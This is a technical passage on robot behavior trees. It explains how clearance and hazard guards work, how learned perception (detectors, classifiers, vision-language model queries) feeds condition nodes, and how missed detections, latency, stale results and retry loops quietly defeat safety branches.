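# Learned perception in behavior tree safety guards: how missed detections disable them and what can be done

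## How a behavior tree guards against danger

A behavior tree organizes the decisions of a robot or a computer game character. It has a root at the top, inner nodes that hold the decision logic, and leaves that either perform an action (drive, grasp, recharge) or check a condition (whether the battery is low). Software runs through the tree many times a second, and each pass determines which action runs. Game programmers developed the method for non-player characters, most famously in the *Halo* series, and roboticists adopted it in the early 2010s. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), the field's standard textbook, describes robotic uses including Scania's autonomous trucks, an entry in Amazon's warehouse-picking contest and a talking home robot called Jibo.

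The older tool for the same job is the finite state machine, in which each state has its own list of transitions to other states. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) points out that N states can have about N² transitions, each of which ties two modules together. A safety reaction such as "stop if someone comes close" then needs a transition out of every state in which the robot moves. In a behavior tree, the designer can write that reaction once, above all the other behaviors.

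### Ticks, statuses and nodes

The root sends a signal called a tick down the tree at a fixed frequency. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it then returns one of three statuses to its parent: Success, Failure or Running.

Each leaf is either an action node or a condition node. An action node carries out a command and returns Running while it works, Success when it finishes, and Failure if it cannot finish. A condition node tests a proposition and returns Success if it is true and Failure if it is false. In the classical formulation, a condition never returns Running, though some extensions use that status for "unknown". Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues (2024) wrote the rules out as program code in *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* because software libraries disagree about them. In their code, a condition that returns anything but Success or Failure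 violates an assertion. They also expect a condition to take a negligible share of the tick's time.

A behavior tree handles every condition the same way, regardless of where the answer comes from. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) gives two examples of conditions, whether the robot has reached its destination and whether an object is detected.

A behavior tree relies mainly on two kinds of inner node, the Sequence and the Fallback. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running, and returns that status. It returns Success only if all its children do, so it works like a logical AND. A Fallback (called a Selector in many libraries) also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops at the first one that returns Success or Running. It returns Failure only if every child fails, so it works like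 a logical OR, or more intuitively an "otherwise".

### The same guard in two shapes

Take a mobile robot that carries goods across a warehouse floor and must stop when a person is near. The simplest tree for it has one condition and one action:

```
Sequence
├── AreaClear?        condition
└── Drive             action
```

If the area is clear, AreaClear? returns Success, the Sequence ticks Drive, and the robot drives. If someone is near, AreaClear? returns Failure and the Sequence stops without ticking Drive. This is a clearance guard, meaning that the task can run only if the check succeeds.

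The other shape starts from the danger:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── PersonNear?   condition
│   └── Stop          action
└── Drive             action
```

When a person is near, PersonNear? returns Success and the inner Sequence ticks Stop. Stop returns Running, so the Fallback does not tick Drive. When nobody is near, PersonNear? returns Failure, so the inner Sequence also returns Failure and the Fallback ticks Drive. This structure is a hazard guard, and the inner Sequence is its safety branch. Colledanchise and Ögren use the same structure for the game Pac-Man, where the tree runs Avoid Ghosts if a ghost is close and Eat Pills if not.

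As long as the conditions return correct results, the two trees behave alike, and Drive receives a tick exactly when nobody is near. This equivalence depends on some details of how the actions are written, which are easy to get wrong.

The hazard guard depends on what Stop returns. The textbook proves that Fallback(Sequence(P, A), B) is equivalent to "if P then A, else B", provided that the actions always return Running. If Stop instead returns Failure because the brake controller has reported a fault, the inner Sequence also returns Failure, and the Fallback runs its next child, Drive, with the person still standing there. A milder problem occurs if Stop returns Success once the wheels have stopped, because the whole tree then returns Success as though the job were finished.

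The clearance guard leaves open what the robot does when no action runs. Ögren and Sprague remark that if the root returns Failure, it is up to the user to supply a suitable response, such as shutting the robot down or putting it in an idle mode. Ghiorzi and colleagues handle interrupted actions with a second signal, halt, which the Sequence sends to any later child still running when an earlier one fails. Halting an action "should cause the robot to stop performing that action", but they leave it to the action node to implement this. If a programmer writes a Drive node that does not handle the halt signal, the motors may keep following the last speed command even if AreaClear? is correct.

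### Why the guard stands on the left and runs at every tick

In a behavior tree, the order of a node's children sets their priority, so a safety check goes to the left of the action it guards. If Drive came before AreaClear? in the clearance guard, the first tick would reach Drive, get Running back, and go no further. AreaClear? would not get its first tick until the drive was over. If the children of the hazard guard's Fallback were swapped, the safety branch would run only if Drive failed.

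Being on the left would be of little use if the check happened once. Its value comes from the fact that every tick starts again from the root. On one tick AreaClear? returns Success and Drive returns Running. A worker steps out from behind a shelf. On the next tick AreaClear? returns Failure, and the Sequence halts Drive in the middle of its run, without Drive containing a single line of code about people. At ten ticks a second, a robot moving at one meter per second travels ten centimeters between checks. (Braking distance comes on top, so "near" has to mean something a good deal larger.)

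Some Sequences instead have memory. They store the position of the child that returned Running and resume there at the next tick, skipping every child to its left. Colledanchise and Ögren illustrate their use with an industrial arm that picks, moves and places parts in a fixed workspace on a production line. Human operators make sure that nothing in the workspace changes, so the arm does not need to check again whether it has picked the part. They advise using memory only where no unexpected event can undo what a finished child achieved. Their advice therefore rules out memory where a person could walk into the robot's path.

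bteng-dev's *guard condition*, the documentation of a small library, gives an example in which a Sequence with memory fails to recheck its guard. The Sequence has two children, PathClear and Navigate. On tick 1, PathClear returns Success and Navigate returns Running. On tick 2, the Sequence resumes at Navigate and does not tick PathClear. If the path has since become blocked, the robot keeps navigating until Navigate ends by itself.

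The hazard guard has the same weakness one level up, in its Fallback. If the Fallback has memory, the whole safety branch gets no more ticks once Drive is running. Memory in the inner Sequence causes the opposite problem. Once Stop is running, the tree does not test PersonNear? again, so a Stop that always returns Running holds the robot in place even after the person has left.

This would be a minor trap if the names were consistent. They are not. Ghiorzi and colleagues compared the textbook's vocabulary with that of BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library, and the plain word "Sequence" turns out to mean opposite things:

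| Behavior at the next tick | Name in the textbook | Name in BehaviorTree.CPP |
|---|---|---|
| Starts again from the first child | Sequence | ReactiveSequence |
| Resumes at the running child | Sequence with memory | Sequence |
| Starts again from the first child | Fallback | ReactiveFallback |
| Resumes at the running child | Fallback with memory | Fallback |

*sequence_node.h File Reference* (Faconti, 2025), part of the library's documentation, states that once a child returns Running, the earlier children "will NOT be ticked again". If an engineer builds the textbook's guard with the library's Sequence node, the guard therefore checks its condition only once. In the Python library py_trees, memory is a setting on each Sequence and Selector. From here on, Sequence and Fallback mean the textbook versions, which have no memory.

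### What the classical safety argument promises

Behavior trees have a reputation for safety that rests partly on a mathematical result, which relies on a formal definition of a behavior tree. Let x be the state of the world relevant to the robot, such as its position, speed and battery charge, and where people are. Ögren and Sprague define a behavior tree as two functions of x. The controller u(x) gives the command to the motors, and the status r(x) is Success, Failure or Running. The status function divides all possible states into a success region S, a failure region F and a running region R. A condition is a tree whose R is empty. Sequence(T₁, T₂) applies T₂'s controller when x is in S₁, the success region of T₁, and T₁'s controller otherwise. Fallback(T₁, T₂) applies T₂'s controller when x is in F₁, the failure region of T₁, and T₁'s controller otherwise.

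The safety result comes from Colledanchise and Ögren's 2014 paper, *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*. They call a tree safe if the state, starting anywhere in an initial region I, never enters an obstacle region O, the set of states that must never occur. Their running example is a drone whose tree is a Sequence of "Guarantee altitude above 1000 ft" and "Perform Mission". The left child is *safeguarding*, which means that it is safe, that it brings the state to its success region within a bounded time, and that I surrounds this success region with a margin of width d. They claim that Sequence(T₁, T₂) is safe whenever T₁ is safeguarding and T₂ moves the state by less than d in one time step.

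While T₁ runs, the state stays out of O, because T₁ is safe. Once the state is in S₁, T₂ takes over. T₂'s steps are too small to cross the margin at once, so the first state outside S₁ lies in I, where T₁ regains control before the state can reach O. This proof assumes nothing about T₂ except the limit on its step size, so T₂ can be full of bugs, and a team can rewrite the mission code without touching the part that keeps the drone off the ground.

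The textbook works this through for a battery. Distance to the charging station and battery level both run from 0 to 100, and the obstacle region is an empty battery. The left child, Guarantee Power Supply, returns Success while the robot is away from the charger with more than 20% left. At 20% it switches to Running and sends the robot home. Going home costs 0.1 points of charge per unit of distance, so the longest trip uses 10. The other task may drain at most 5 points in a step, which means that the guard takes over at 15% in the worst case, and the robot arrives with 5% to spare. (Once at the charger it stays until the battery is full, or it would flip back and forth around the 20% mark.)

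In *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B*, Tadiello and Troubitsyna (2022) formally verified a small clearance guard using a modeling language and its proof software. Their robot starts 10 meters from a wall and may move one meter closer only if it is at least 5 meters away. They proved that the distance never falls below 3 meters. The last permitted step ends at 4 meters, which leaves a margin of one meter.

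In all of these cases, the status is a function of the true state x, and the condition returns Success if and only if x lies in the region the designer intended. Tadiello and Troubitsyna's model is a clear example, because the condition and the safety property use the same distance variable, with no sensor in between that could be wrong.

This idealization is tolerable for a battery. The condition compares a measured number with a threshold, so if the gauge is never off by more than two points, the designer can raise the threshold from 20 to 22 and keep the proof. A camera-based PersonNear? cannot be fixed this way, because it turns an image into a yes or no, and a wider margin cannot absorb a wrong answer. When a person is near, the robot's state still leaves S₁ and enters the margin, as the geometry requires. But T₁ takes control there only if the condition's status changes, and if the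 model still outputs "clear", the switch that the proof depends on does not happen.

(Even with perfect answers the person example asks for more than the battery does, because people move on their own. Standing still has to count as safe, and the margin has to cover the person's step as well as the robot's.)

*Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (Safronov, Colledanchise and Natale, 2020) states that the classical true-or-false reading of a condition presupposes that "the conditions involve observable variables". It lists furniture and doors that block the view, poor light and sensor noise as things that break this assumption in practice. Its harmless example is a robot that should grasp an object when it is close but cannot tell where the object is. The same problem arises when a safety guard's condition depends on something the robot cannot reliably observe.

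### Misses and false alarms

A guard can be wrong in two ways. A *miss* is the dangerous one: a person is near and the robot drives on. A *false alarm* is the opposite, a stop with nobody there. These words describe what happens on the warehouse floor, and they are the same for both shapes. The status that the condition returns is not:

| Situation | AreaClear? in the clearance guard | PersonNear? in the hazard guard | Robot |
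|---|---|---|---|
| Person near, correct answer | Failure | Success | stops |
| Person near, wrong answer (miss) | false Success | false Failure | drives |
| Nobody near, correct answer | Success | Failure | drives |
| Nobody near, wrong answer (false alarm) | false Failure | false Success | stops |

The same reversal affects the terms "false negative" and "false positive". Missing a person in front of the robot is a false negative for a model that detects people, but a false positive for a model that recognizes clear floor. A low false-positive rate is therefore a sign of safety in the clearance guard, while in the hazard guard it means only that the robot seldom stops unnecessarily.

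## How a trained model becomes a condition node

A condition node that checks a battery takes only a few lines of code. An example in the documentation for the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many research robots use, receives the battery's messages, compares the charge with a 30% threshold, and saves the result as a true-or-false value called battery_low_warning. Other nodes can then look it up.

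Such values go on the *blackboard*, a shared memory that every node in the tree can read and write. Without it, nodes could pass on only a status, as Kelley (2024) explains in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, which introduces Dendron, a Python library for building language-model agents as behavior trees.

### From image to status

A camera-based PersonNear? takes the same route with a trained model in the middle:

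```
image → model → score 0.62 → cut-off 0.50 → "person near" → Success
```

Each arrow discards information. The image covers one direction at one moment and does not show a worker behind a shelf. The model turns the pixels into a single number, which does not show where the person stands, how much of the person is visible or which part of the image produced the score. The cut-off then replaces the number with Success or Failure. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become Success, and 0.49 and 0.01 both become Failure, although 0.49 and 0.51 may come from consecutive frames of the same scene. The parent node receives only this status, so it cannot slow the robot down when the model has low confidence in "nobody near".

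A designer can save the score on the blackboard, as the ROS example saves the raw battery message beside the flag. But a Sequence or Fallback selects its next child by status alone, so the saved score has no effect unless another node tests it.

*TreeAgent* (2026), a system that labels forestry data, makes this uniformity explicit in its decision structure (which is not a behavior tree). Some nodes do arithmetic on measurements and others query a VLM about an image. Both kinds must return 0 or 1, and the program picks the next node the same way for both.

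### A classifier trained for one check

The simplest learned condition is a small model that answers only one question. Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation*, built such conditions for a robot that screws caps onto chemistry vials. To check whether a cap sits properly, they trained one model on camera images, one on force readings from the robot's wrist and one on images from touch sensors in the gripper, using a few hundred examples per class for each model.

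The force model gives a score for every time step of a two-second recording. The software averages these scores and applies a cut-off of 0.5, which leaves a 0 or a 1. It then multiplies each model's 0 or 1 by a hand-set weight, adds up the results and returns Success if the total is at least 0.5. (The printed formula also divides by the number of models. With weights that add up to one, three models could then never reach 0.5, so the division is presumably a slip.)

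Applying the cut-off to each model's score before voting can change the status the node returns. Suppose three equally weighted models give scores of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 for "cap seated properly". After the cut-off, these count as 1, 1 and 0, so the vote comes to 0.67 and the node returns Success. Averaging the raw scores would give 0.36 and return Failure, because the average reflects how far each score is from the cut-off.

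### An object detector's empty list

An object detector returns a list of detected objects, each with a class such as "person", a box marking its place in the image, and a confidence score. A condition node turns this list into a status by checking whether it contains a person. PersonNear? returns Success if it does, and AreaClear? returns Success if it does not.

The designer infers that the floor is empty from an empty list of detections, because the detector has no output that means "this floor is empty". The list can also be empty because a person scored just below the detector's cut-off, the lens is dirty, or the relevant class is not among those the detector is set to look for.

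Kelley's inspection agent, which has this structure, looks for damage at bus stops through a camera on a vehicle. The user types in the kinds of object that matter, and YOLO-World, a detector that accepts class names as text, searches each image for them. If it finds any, a VLM assesses whether the boxed objects need maintenance. If it finds none, the tree runs a node that "confirms that the scene is clean". If the user typed only "sign" and "bench", the tree would confirm a smashed glass shelter as clean whenever neither was in view. For his evaluation, Kelley replaced this node with one that skips the image, so his reported 94% accuracy seems to exclude the images in which the detector found nothing. Those images are needed to measure how often an empty detection list is wrong.

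A crashed detector produces no entries either. py_trees_ros, the package that connects py_trees to ROS, includes a node that writes True to the blackboard if a message has arrived since the last tick and False otherwise. This is sensible for a push button. But if a detector sends a message only when it finds a person, the node writes False at every tick whether the floor is empty or the camera is unplugged.

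### A question put to a vision-language model

With a VLM, the condition can be an ordinary sentence, and nobody has to train a model for it. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025) also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the sentences. A user tells the robot what to do, and GPT-4o drafts a behavior tree that can include VisualCheck nodes, each with a free-text condition such as "cup contains liquid". The user can correct the draft in a chat or edit it directly.

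When a tick reaches a VisualCheck node, the software inserts the node's text into a fixed prompt and sends it to GPT-4o with the current image from the robot's camera. The prompt describes the model as a helper for visually impaired users and a five-time world champion in this game. It asks for a Yes or No answer and a one-sentence reason of fewer than 50 words, which the model returns in separate fields.

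Only the answer, not the explanation that comes with it, determines which branch runs. In one example, GPT-4o answered No for a cup and explained that it looked empty "except for visible liquid residue at the bottom". The explanation indicated a borderline case, but the status was Failure, the same as for a spotless cup.

Wake and colleagues tested the system on a two-armed humanoid robot in a café scenario. Two cups stood on a table, one with coffee and one empty. The robot had to put both in the trash after pouring any liquid into a bucket. In all ten trials, GPT-4o generated a valid tree and both cups ended up in the trash. The robot followed the correct branch in eight trials. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook the coffee-stained empty cup for one that held liquid, and the robot tried to pour it out. Wake and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's image recognition, since nothing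 blocked the view and a person could have judged the cup correctly from the same picture.

Both errors were needless pours, which are harmless false alarms if the danger is coffee in the trash. A miss would have sent a full cup straight into the bin. That never happened, but the robot handled only ten full cups, so a true miss rate of one in four would still be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. The final state of the table would not have revealed the errors, because both cups reached the trash whichever branch ran.

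GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 8 out of 10 is a poor guide to what current models can do, but the same design is used with newer ones. *From Dialogue to Execution* (Suzuki, Hori and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that goes through the steps of making a smoothie with toy fruit. After each action, a Gemini model receives images from just before and just after it and gives a yes-or-no judgment on a condition such as IsStrawberryInBlender. If the condition returns Failure, the robot tries the action again, up to three attempts in all, and then notifies a member of staff. The pair of images shows the model what the action changed, which a single image cannot. Gemini 2.5 Flash planned the task, but the paper does not name the version that answered the conditions. The experiment did not measure the conditions' errors separately, so it gives no newer figure to compare with the café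 result. The paper does advise returning Failure when the model is uncertain.

In other projects, a model writes part or all of the tree but does not evaluate its conditions. In *Addressing Failures in Robotics using Vision-Based Language Models (VLMs) and Behavior Trees*, Ahmad, Styrud and Krueger (2024) gave GPT-4 images of a simulated peg-in-hole task and used it to identify the condition missing from the tree, such as "hole free". Their planner then placed that condition before the insertion. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter VLM to write entire trees with guards such as is_grasped, but used separate perception software to locate objects.

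The difference matters for a safety argument in *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (Adami, Zudaire and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot arm that probes objects to measure their weight and friction. The paper calls the tree a "deterministic safety filter" against a VLM's hallucinations, because a check on the robot's physical state returns Failure when a command is impossible. This works as long as the check does not depend on the VLM. In the café, GPT-4o both wrote the checks and answered them, so the tree had no independent measurement to contradict a misread image.

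A prompt can ask for more than Yes or No. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the drone's software accepts a reply only if it follows a fixed format, which includes fields for the model's confidence and the time it took. But Kelley finds that the confidence numbers models give on request tend to be round and very high, and doubts that they have any connection with how often the model is right.

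### Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no"

Dendron has a condition node, the CompletionCondition, that gets its answer without asking the model to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The designer supplies a question and a fixed set of answers, for example "yes" and "no". The node appends each answer to the question, runs the model on the resulting texts, and picks the answer with the highest probability. A *success function*, also written by the designer, then maps each answer to a status. For a question q, a set of answers A and a success function s,

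status = s(a\*), where a\* is the answer a in A with the largest P(a | q).

Kelley's chat agent uses the node to detect when a conversation is over. The model is given the user's last words and the question of whether the user is saying goodbye. The node recognizes "Peace out!" as well as "Goodbye", and it also recognizes "¡Hasta luego!" if the model is multilingual.

The success function also determines which kind of guard the node can serve as. For the question "Is a person near?", mapping "yes" to Success gives PersonNear?, and mapping "no" to Success gives AreaClear?. If an engineer reverses the mapping in a guard meant to check that the area is clear, the guard lets the robot drive only when a person is near.

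The comparison is purely relative, so "yes" wins with a probability of 0.04 if "no" has 0.03, even though the model has put 0.93 on other continuations. Kelley cites work by Holtzman and colleagues from 2022 on *surface form competition*, in which different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. If "computer" is on the list and "PC" is not, the probability the model assigns to "PC" doesn't count towards "computer", and a worse answer may win. Suppose a guard uses a model to check whether anyone is in the robot's path, and the model gives 0.30 to "no", 0.25 to "yes" and 0.20 to "one person". The two affirmative answers add up to 0.45, but "one person" is not an option, so "no" wins and the robot drives on. In Kelley's experience, choosing the answers and success function carefully avoids the problem, though he gives no measurements of it.

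The question must be worded with the same care. To detect users who are trying to extract a secret password, Kelley had to add that the model should not answer "yes" merely because someone mentions passwords. Even then, scores for the same question ranged from 0.54 to 0.98 across six small models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

This method also produces a confidence score, and Dendron can write the probabilities to the blackboard. The engineer needs access to those probabilities, which any model running on the robot's own computer provides but a commercial service may not.

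### Answers that arrive late

A condition should take only a negligible share of a tick, which leaves almost no time to run a trained model. *BehaVerify* (2026), which presents a tool for proving properties of behavior trees, assumes that the environment changes only between ticks. At ten ticks a second, all the nodes on the path must together finish within a tenth of a second.

A small classifier can finish within a tick, but large models generally take much longer. *IntentNav* (2026) reports an average of 1.28 seconds for a VLM that chooses a wheeled robot's next destination on a laptop graphics processor. That time consists of a fixed 0.71 seconds plus about 0.06 seconds for each candidate destination. One pass through Kelley's whole inspection tree took up to a minute on a single graphics card. In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026), Gemini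 1.5 Pro needed about 25 seconds to summarize what a robot's action had changed, and lighter models were faster but less accurate. None of these systems was answering a simple yes-or-no question, and the two slowest used old models. A current model with a short question may well be quicker, but it would have to be more than ten times as fast as IntentNav's to fit into a tick.

If the condition node waits for the model's output, the whole tree waits too, including every other guard. py_trees' *Terminology* therefore recommends keeping ticks light and doing slow work elsewhere, with a node that only starts the work, monitors it and collects the result. Waiting did no harm in the café because the robot stood still during a VisualCheck and nobody refilled the cup in the meantime, but a robot driving toward a person cannot wait.

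The node could instead return Running until the model's answer is ready, although strictly speaking this makes it an action. In both guard shapes, Drive then gets no tick while the model is computing, which is safe but hardly useful. IntentNav takes 1.28 seconds per answer, so at ten ticks a second Drive would run on about one tick in fourteen.

The usual solution is to run the model in the background and have the condition read its latest result from the blackboard. Adami, Zudaire and colleagues do this with ordinary sensor data, on a robot whose camera delivers 30 images a second and whose control loop runs 1,000 times a second. The newest image is at most about a thirtieth of a second old, and a robot moving at one meter per second covers about three centimeters in that time.

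Suppose a slow model needs T seconds per image and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last. Its answer describes the scene at the start of the computation, so it is already T seconds old when it arrives. The tree then uses it for another T seconds, until the next answer replaces it, and by then it is 2T seconds old. For IntentNav's 1.28 seconds, that is about 2.6 seconds. In that time, a robot moving at one meter per second and a person walking toward it at 1.4 meters per second close a gap of six meters. The margin d therefore has to exceed the movement in 2T seconds, however often the tree ticks, rather than the movement in one time step as in the classical safety proof.

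*WISE* (2026), an agent that plays Minecraft, waits even longer. It collects images until it has 16 or 25 seconds have passed, then sends them to its VLM. In the meantime, it keeps acting on the last stored result. This delay is reasonable for recording where useful things are, since they mostly stay put, but less suitable for detecting people, who move around.

*Acting While Understanding* (2026) measured how outdated perception results affect performance, though in a model that controls a robot arm directly rather than in a behavior tree. On a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, the score fell from 92.0 to 85.2 when the controller simply reused stored interpretations of the scene. Training the controller to expect the delay and giving it a record of its recent actions brought the score back up to 91.2. A Sequence or Fallback can't compensate in a comparable way, because it receives the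 same Success whether the result is old or fresh.

Some library settings let a condition node keep returning an old result indefinitely. In py_trees_ros, the nodes that receive messages store the latest message but not when it arrived. By default, a node clears the stored message each time it restarts and returns Running until a new one arrives. Under the setting NEVER, it keeps the old message, so a node that only waits for data will "always return" Success after its first Success. The setting is meant for data such as maps, which arrive once and stay valid. An older ROS node that compares a blackboard value with an expected one can likewise keep its first match, for example to remember that the robot has reached a subgoal. An AreaClear? node built this way would keep returning Success after detecting an empty floor once, even if the area was no longer clear.

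The designer also has to decide what the condition node returns before the model produces its first output. A py_trees_ros node that checks incoming data can return either Running or Failure before any arrives, and the documentation suggests Failure for a check that selects a branch under a Fallback. PersonNear? in the hazard guard is such a check, so it returns Failure while the model is still loading, and the robot drives.

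*Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight* (2026) divides the work differently in an agent that operates software with a keyboard and mouse. A VLM takes several seconds per turn, and in that time a ball can reverse direction or an obstacle can pass the point where the agent should have jumped. The VLM therefore specifies in advance which visual events matter, and a fast detector watches the incoming images for them. When the detector finds one, the same VLM picks a response from the current image without its usual reasoning step. This shortens the delay considerably, but an event that the detector misses does not trigger the quick response.

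## How a missed detection disables a safety branch

In the warehouse example, the robot's hazard guard ticks ten times a second while the robot drives at one meter per second. A worker is kneeling beside a pallet two meters ahead. The camera works and the detector processes every image but returns an empty list.

### What happens on each tick

On the first tick, the list contains no person, so PersonNear? returns Failure. The tree then skips Stop and ticks Drive, as it would on an empty floor.

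| Node | Nobody near | Person near, detected | Person near, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonNear? | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Stop | no tick | Running | no tick |
| Inner Sequence | Failure | Running | Failure |
| Drive | Running | no tick | Running |
| Root Fallback | Running | Running | Running |

The first and last columns are identical, so a log of node statuses looks the same whether the floor is empty or the robot is heading for the worker. The root returns Running in all three cases.

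On the second tick the worker is 1.9 meters away, on the third 1.8, and the statuses stay the same. If the detector first finds the worker on the 13th tick, at 0.8 meters, the log would contain twelve ticks of ordinary driving followed by a person, just as if someone had stepped out from behind the pallet at that moment. Only the recorded images would show that the person had been there all along.

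Behavior tree software catches some errors. For example, BehaviorTree.CPP source code published in the ROS documentation throws an exception if a child node returns the status IDLE. But Failure is a valid status for a condition to return, so the software accepts it whether or not it is correct.

PersonNear? returns Failure whenever it detects no one nearby, so a Failure doesn't reveal a missed detection. On an empty floor, the node returns Failure 36,000 times an hour, so an alarm triggered by every Failure would be useless.

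Influence regions also show formally why the tree never reaches an undefined situation. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses the *influence region* of a node, which is the set of states in which that node can affect what the tree does. In the hazard guard, Stop's region is the set of states in which PersonNear? returns Success. Drive's region is the set of states in which PersonNear? returns Failure, provided that Stop always returns Running. Together the two regions cover every state, so when the detector misses the worker, the current state moves directly from Stop's region to Drive's, leaving no gap for the software to report.

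A risk assessment can also overlook the problem. In *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025) worked with an automotive manufacturer on a robot that collects parts for an assembly line. They applied failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method that lists how each step can fail, why, and with what consequences, to each action in the tree. For the action Pick, they list two failures, "item not picked" and "item dropped", and attribute them to an inaccurate grasping point or a worn gripper. They list having the right gripper as a prerequisite.

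The same tree has a condition, GripperNotAttached?, which starts the subtree that attaches the gripper. If it falsely returns Failure, the robot goes to pick parts without the right gripper. An analysis that starts only from actions has no row for this error. The simplest fix would be to add two rows for every condition, one for a false Success and one for a false Failure.

### Why a dead sensor is easier to notice

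If the camera's driver crashes, messages stop arriving, and a few lines of code can detect that. The *Collision Monitor Node* in Nav2, a navigation package for ROS robots, stops the robot if a sensor has delivered no new data for a set time, two seconds by default. That is rather long for the warehouse robot, which would travel two meters without new camera data. The Collision Monitor's sample configuration sets the limit for a laser scanner to 0.2 seconds.

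A time-out like this checks only that data arrives, not that it is correct. A detector that publishes an empty list ten times a second passes, as does a camera driver that keeps sending the same image with a new time stamp. The time-out also works only if the detector sends a message for every image, even when it detects nothing.

Safety checks that don't use trained models can also miss obstacles. The Collision Monitor stops the robot when at least four obstacle points (the number is adjustable) lie inside a zone around it. At a distance of three meters, a laser scanner with one beam per degree places its points about five centimeters apart, so a leg 12 centimeters wide gets two or three points, too few to trigger a stop. But an engineer can calculate this in advance from the beam spacing, then lower the threshold or buy a finer scanner. No comparable formula gives the distance at which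 a trained detector that overlooks a kneeling worker will start to detect them.

### The dangerous status depends on the shape of the guard

In the hazard guard, the miss came from a false Failure. In a clearance guard, it comes from a false Success:

| Guard | False Success | False Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance guard: Sequence(AreaClear?, Drive) | **Dangerous:** the Sequence ticks Drive with a person near | Nuisance: the Sequence halts Drive with nobody near |
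| Hazard guard: Fallback(Sequence(PersonNear?, Stop), Drive) | Nuisance: the Sequence ticks Stop with nobody near | **Dangerous:** the Fallback ticks Drive with a person near |

Rietz and colleagues give an example of a clearance guard in a simulated warehouse, where a small robot fetches items while a much larger forklift drives around. The condition "Safe (from Forklift)" is at the left of the tree. If it returns Failure, the whole tree returns Failure and triggers an emergency stop. A false Failure causes a needless emergency stop, while a false Success lets the robot keep fetching items in front of the forklift.

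False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. When a robot stops for a person who isn't there, it delays work and someone soon complains. A robot that fails to detect a worker and passes half a meter away still completes its delivery, so the miss can go unnoticed. Engineers who adjust the guard in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and may make misses more frequent by trying to reduce them.

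It is tempting to think that a clearance guard is safer because it demands a positive "clear" before the robot may move. That depends on where the "clear" comes from. Behavior trees have a node type called a decorator, which has a single child and changes that child's status. Colledanchise and Ögren describe an *invert* decorator, which swaps Success and Failure. With it, an engineer can build a clearance guard from a person detector:

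```
Sequence
├── Invert
│   └── PersonNear?   condition
└── Drive             action
```

When the detector misses the kneeling worker, PersonNear? returns Failure, Invert turns this into Success, and the Sequence ticks Drive. The robot drives on in the same frames as before. Renaming the combination of Invert and PersonNear? to AreaClear? would make the tree look more cautious without changing any return value. Changing the result requires different evidence, such as the output of a model trained to recognize visible free floor.

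Inversion can also make a guard less safe when no data arrives. A programmer who writes AreaClear? directly may have it return Failure when there is no data, which stops the robot. If PersonNear? follows the same rule under an Invert node, the node turns its Failure into Success and the robot drives.

### One wrong answer is enough in a retry loop

Besides using conditions to guard running actions, many trees use them to check whether a finished action worked, and repeat the action if it didn't. The smoothie robot described by Suzuki and colleagues tries up to three times before calling a member of staff, and Ghzouli and colleagues recommend a similar rule for failed picks.

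Suppose the action fails every time, and the check wrongly passes a failed attempt with probability 0.05. The loop ends at the first Success, so a single wrong answer is enough. The tree reaches the end of three attempts without a false pass with probability 0.95³, which makes the chance of at least one false pass

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143,

or about 14%, if the errors are independent. With ten attempts it would be 40%. A designer who raises the limit to make the robot more persistent also gives the check more chances to be wrong.

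This calculation describes an action that cannot succeed, such as turning a cap that sits crooked on its thread. The loop does much better when the action fails only occasionally. If each attempt fails with probability 0.2 and the check never rejects a good result, the probability that three attempts end in a false pass is about 1.2%, because the second attempt usually works.

The vial-capping robot built by Fakhruldeen and colleagues had such a loop. After each quarter turn, a condition based on force and touch readings checked whether the cap was tight, and the robot turned it again if it was not. A false Success here can expose people to toxic chemicals from a badly closed vial. In 25 complete runs, the robot sealed the vial 22 times. One run reached the limit on the number of turns, which the tree could report. In the other two, the tree wrongly returned Success, and the error could be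 found only by inspecting the vial.

The fastening step had made no errors in its 50 separate trials, half of them with caps that were not yet tight. The false successes in complete runs are consistent with this result, because a complete run repeats the check. A complete run took 328 seconds on average, compared with 37 for placing the cap and 33 for a fastening trial. If one trial was one turn, a run contained roughly eight turns, and the condition had to recognize a loose cap about seven times. A false-pass rate of 1.2% per check would then produce a false success in 8% of runs, the same as two in 25. A condition with that rate would also have about a 75% chance of making no errors in 25 trials with loose caps. This rough estimate shows how a check can make no errors when tested once per trial and still fail in a loop.

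It also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful here. The touch model often mistook a loose cap for a tight one, which Fakhruldeen and colleagues attribute partly to crossed or dirty threads. Dirt on a thread is still there at the next turn, so the same error may repeat. In the extreme case, the check is wrong about a given vial every time or right every time, and three attempts carry the same 5% risk as one. Assuming independence is therefore pessimistic for a retry loop.

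### Twenty frames are not twenty chances

When a person is in front of a moving robot, it is optimistic to assume that detection errors are independent across frames. The robot can stop as soon as the detector finds the person in one frame, so a complete miss requires an error in every frame, which is less likely if errors are independent than if they tend to occur together.

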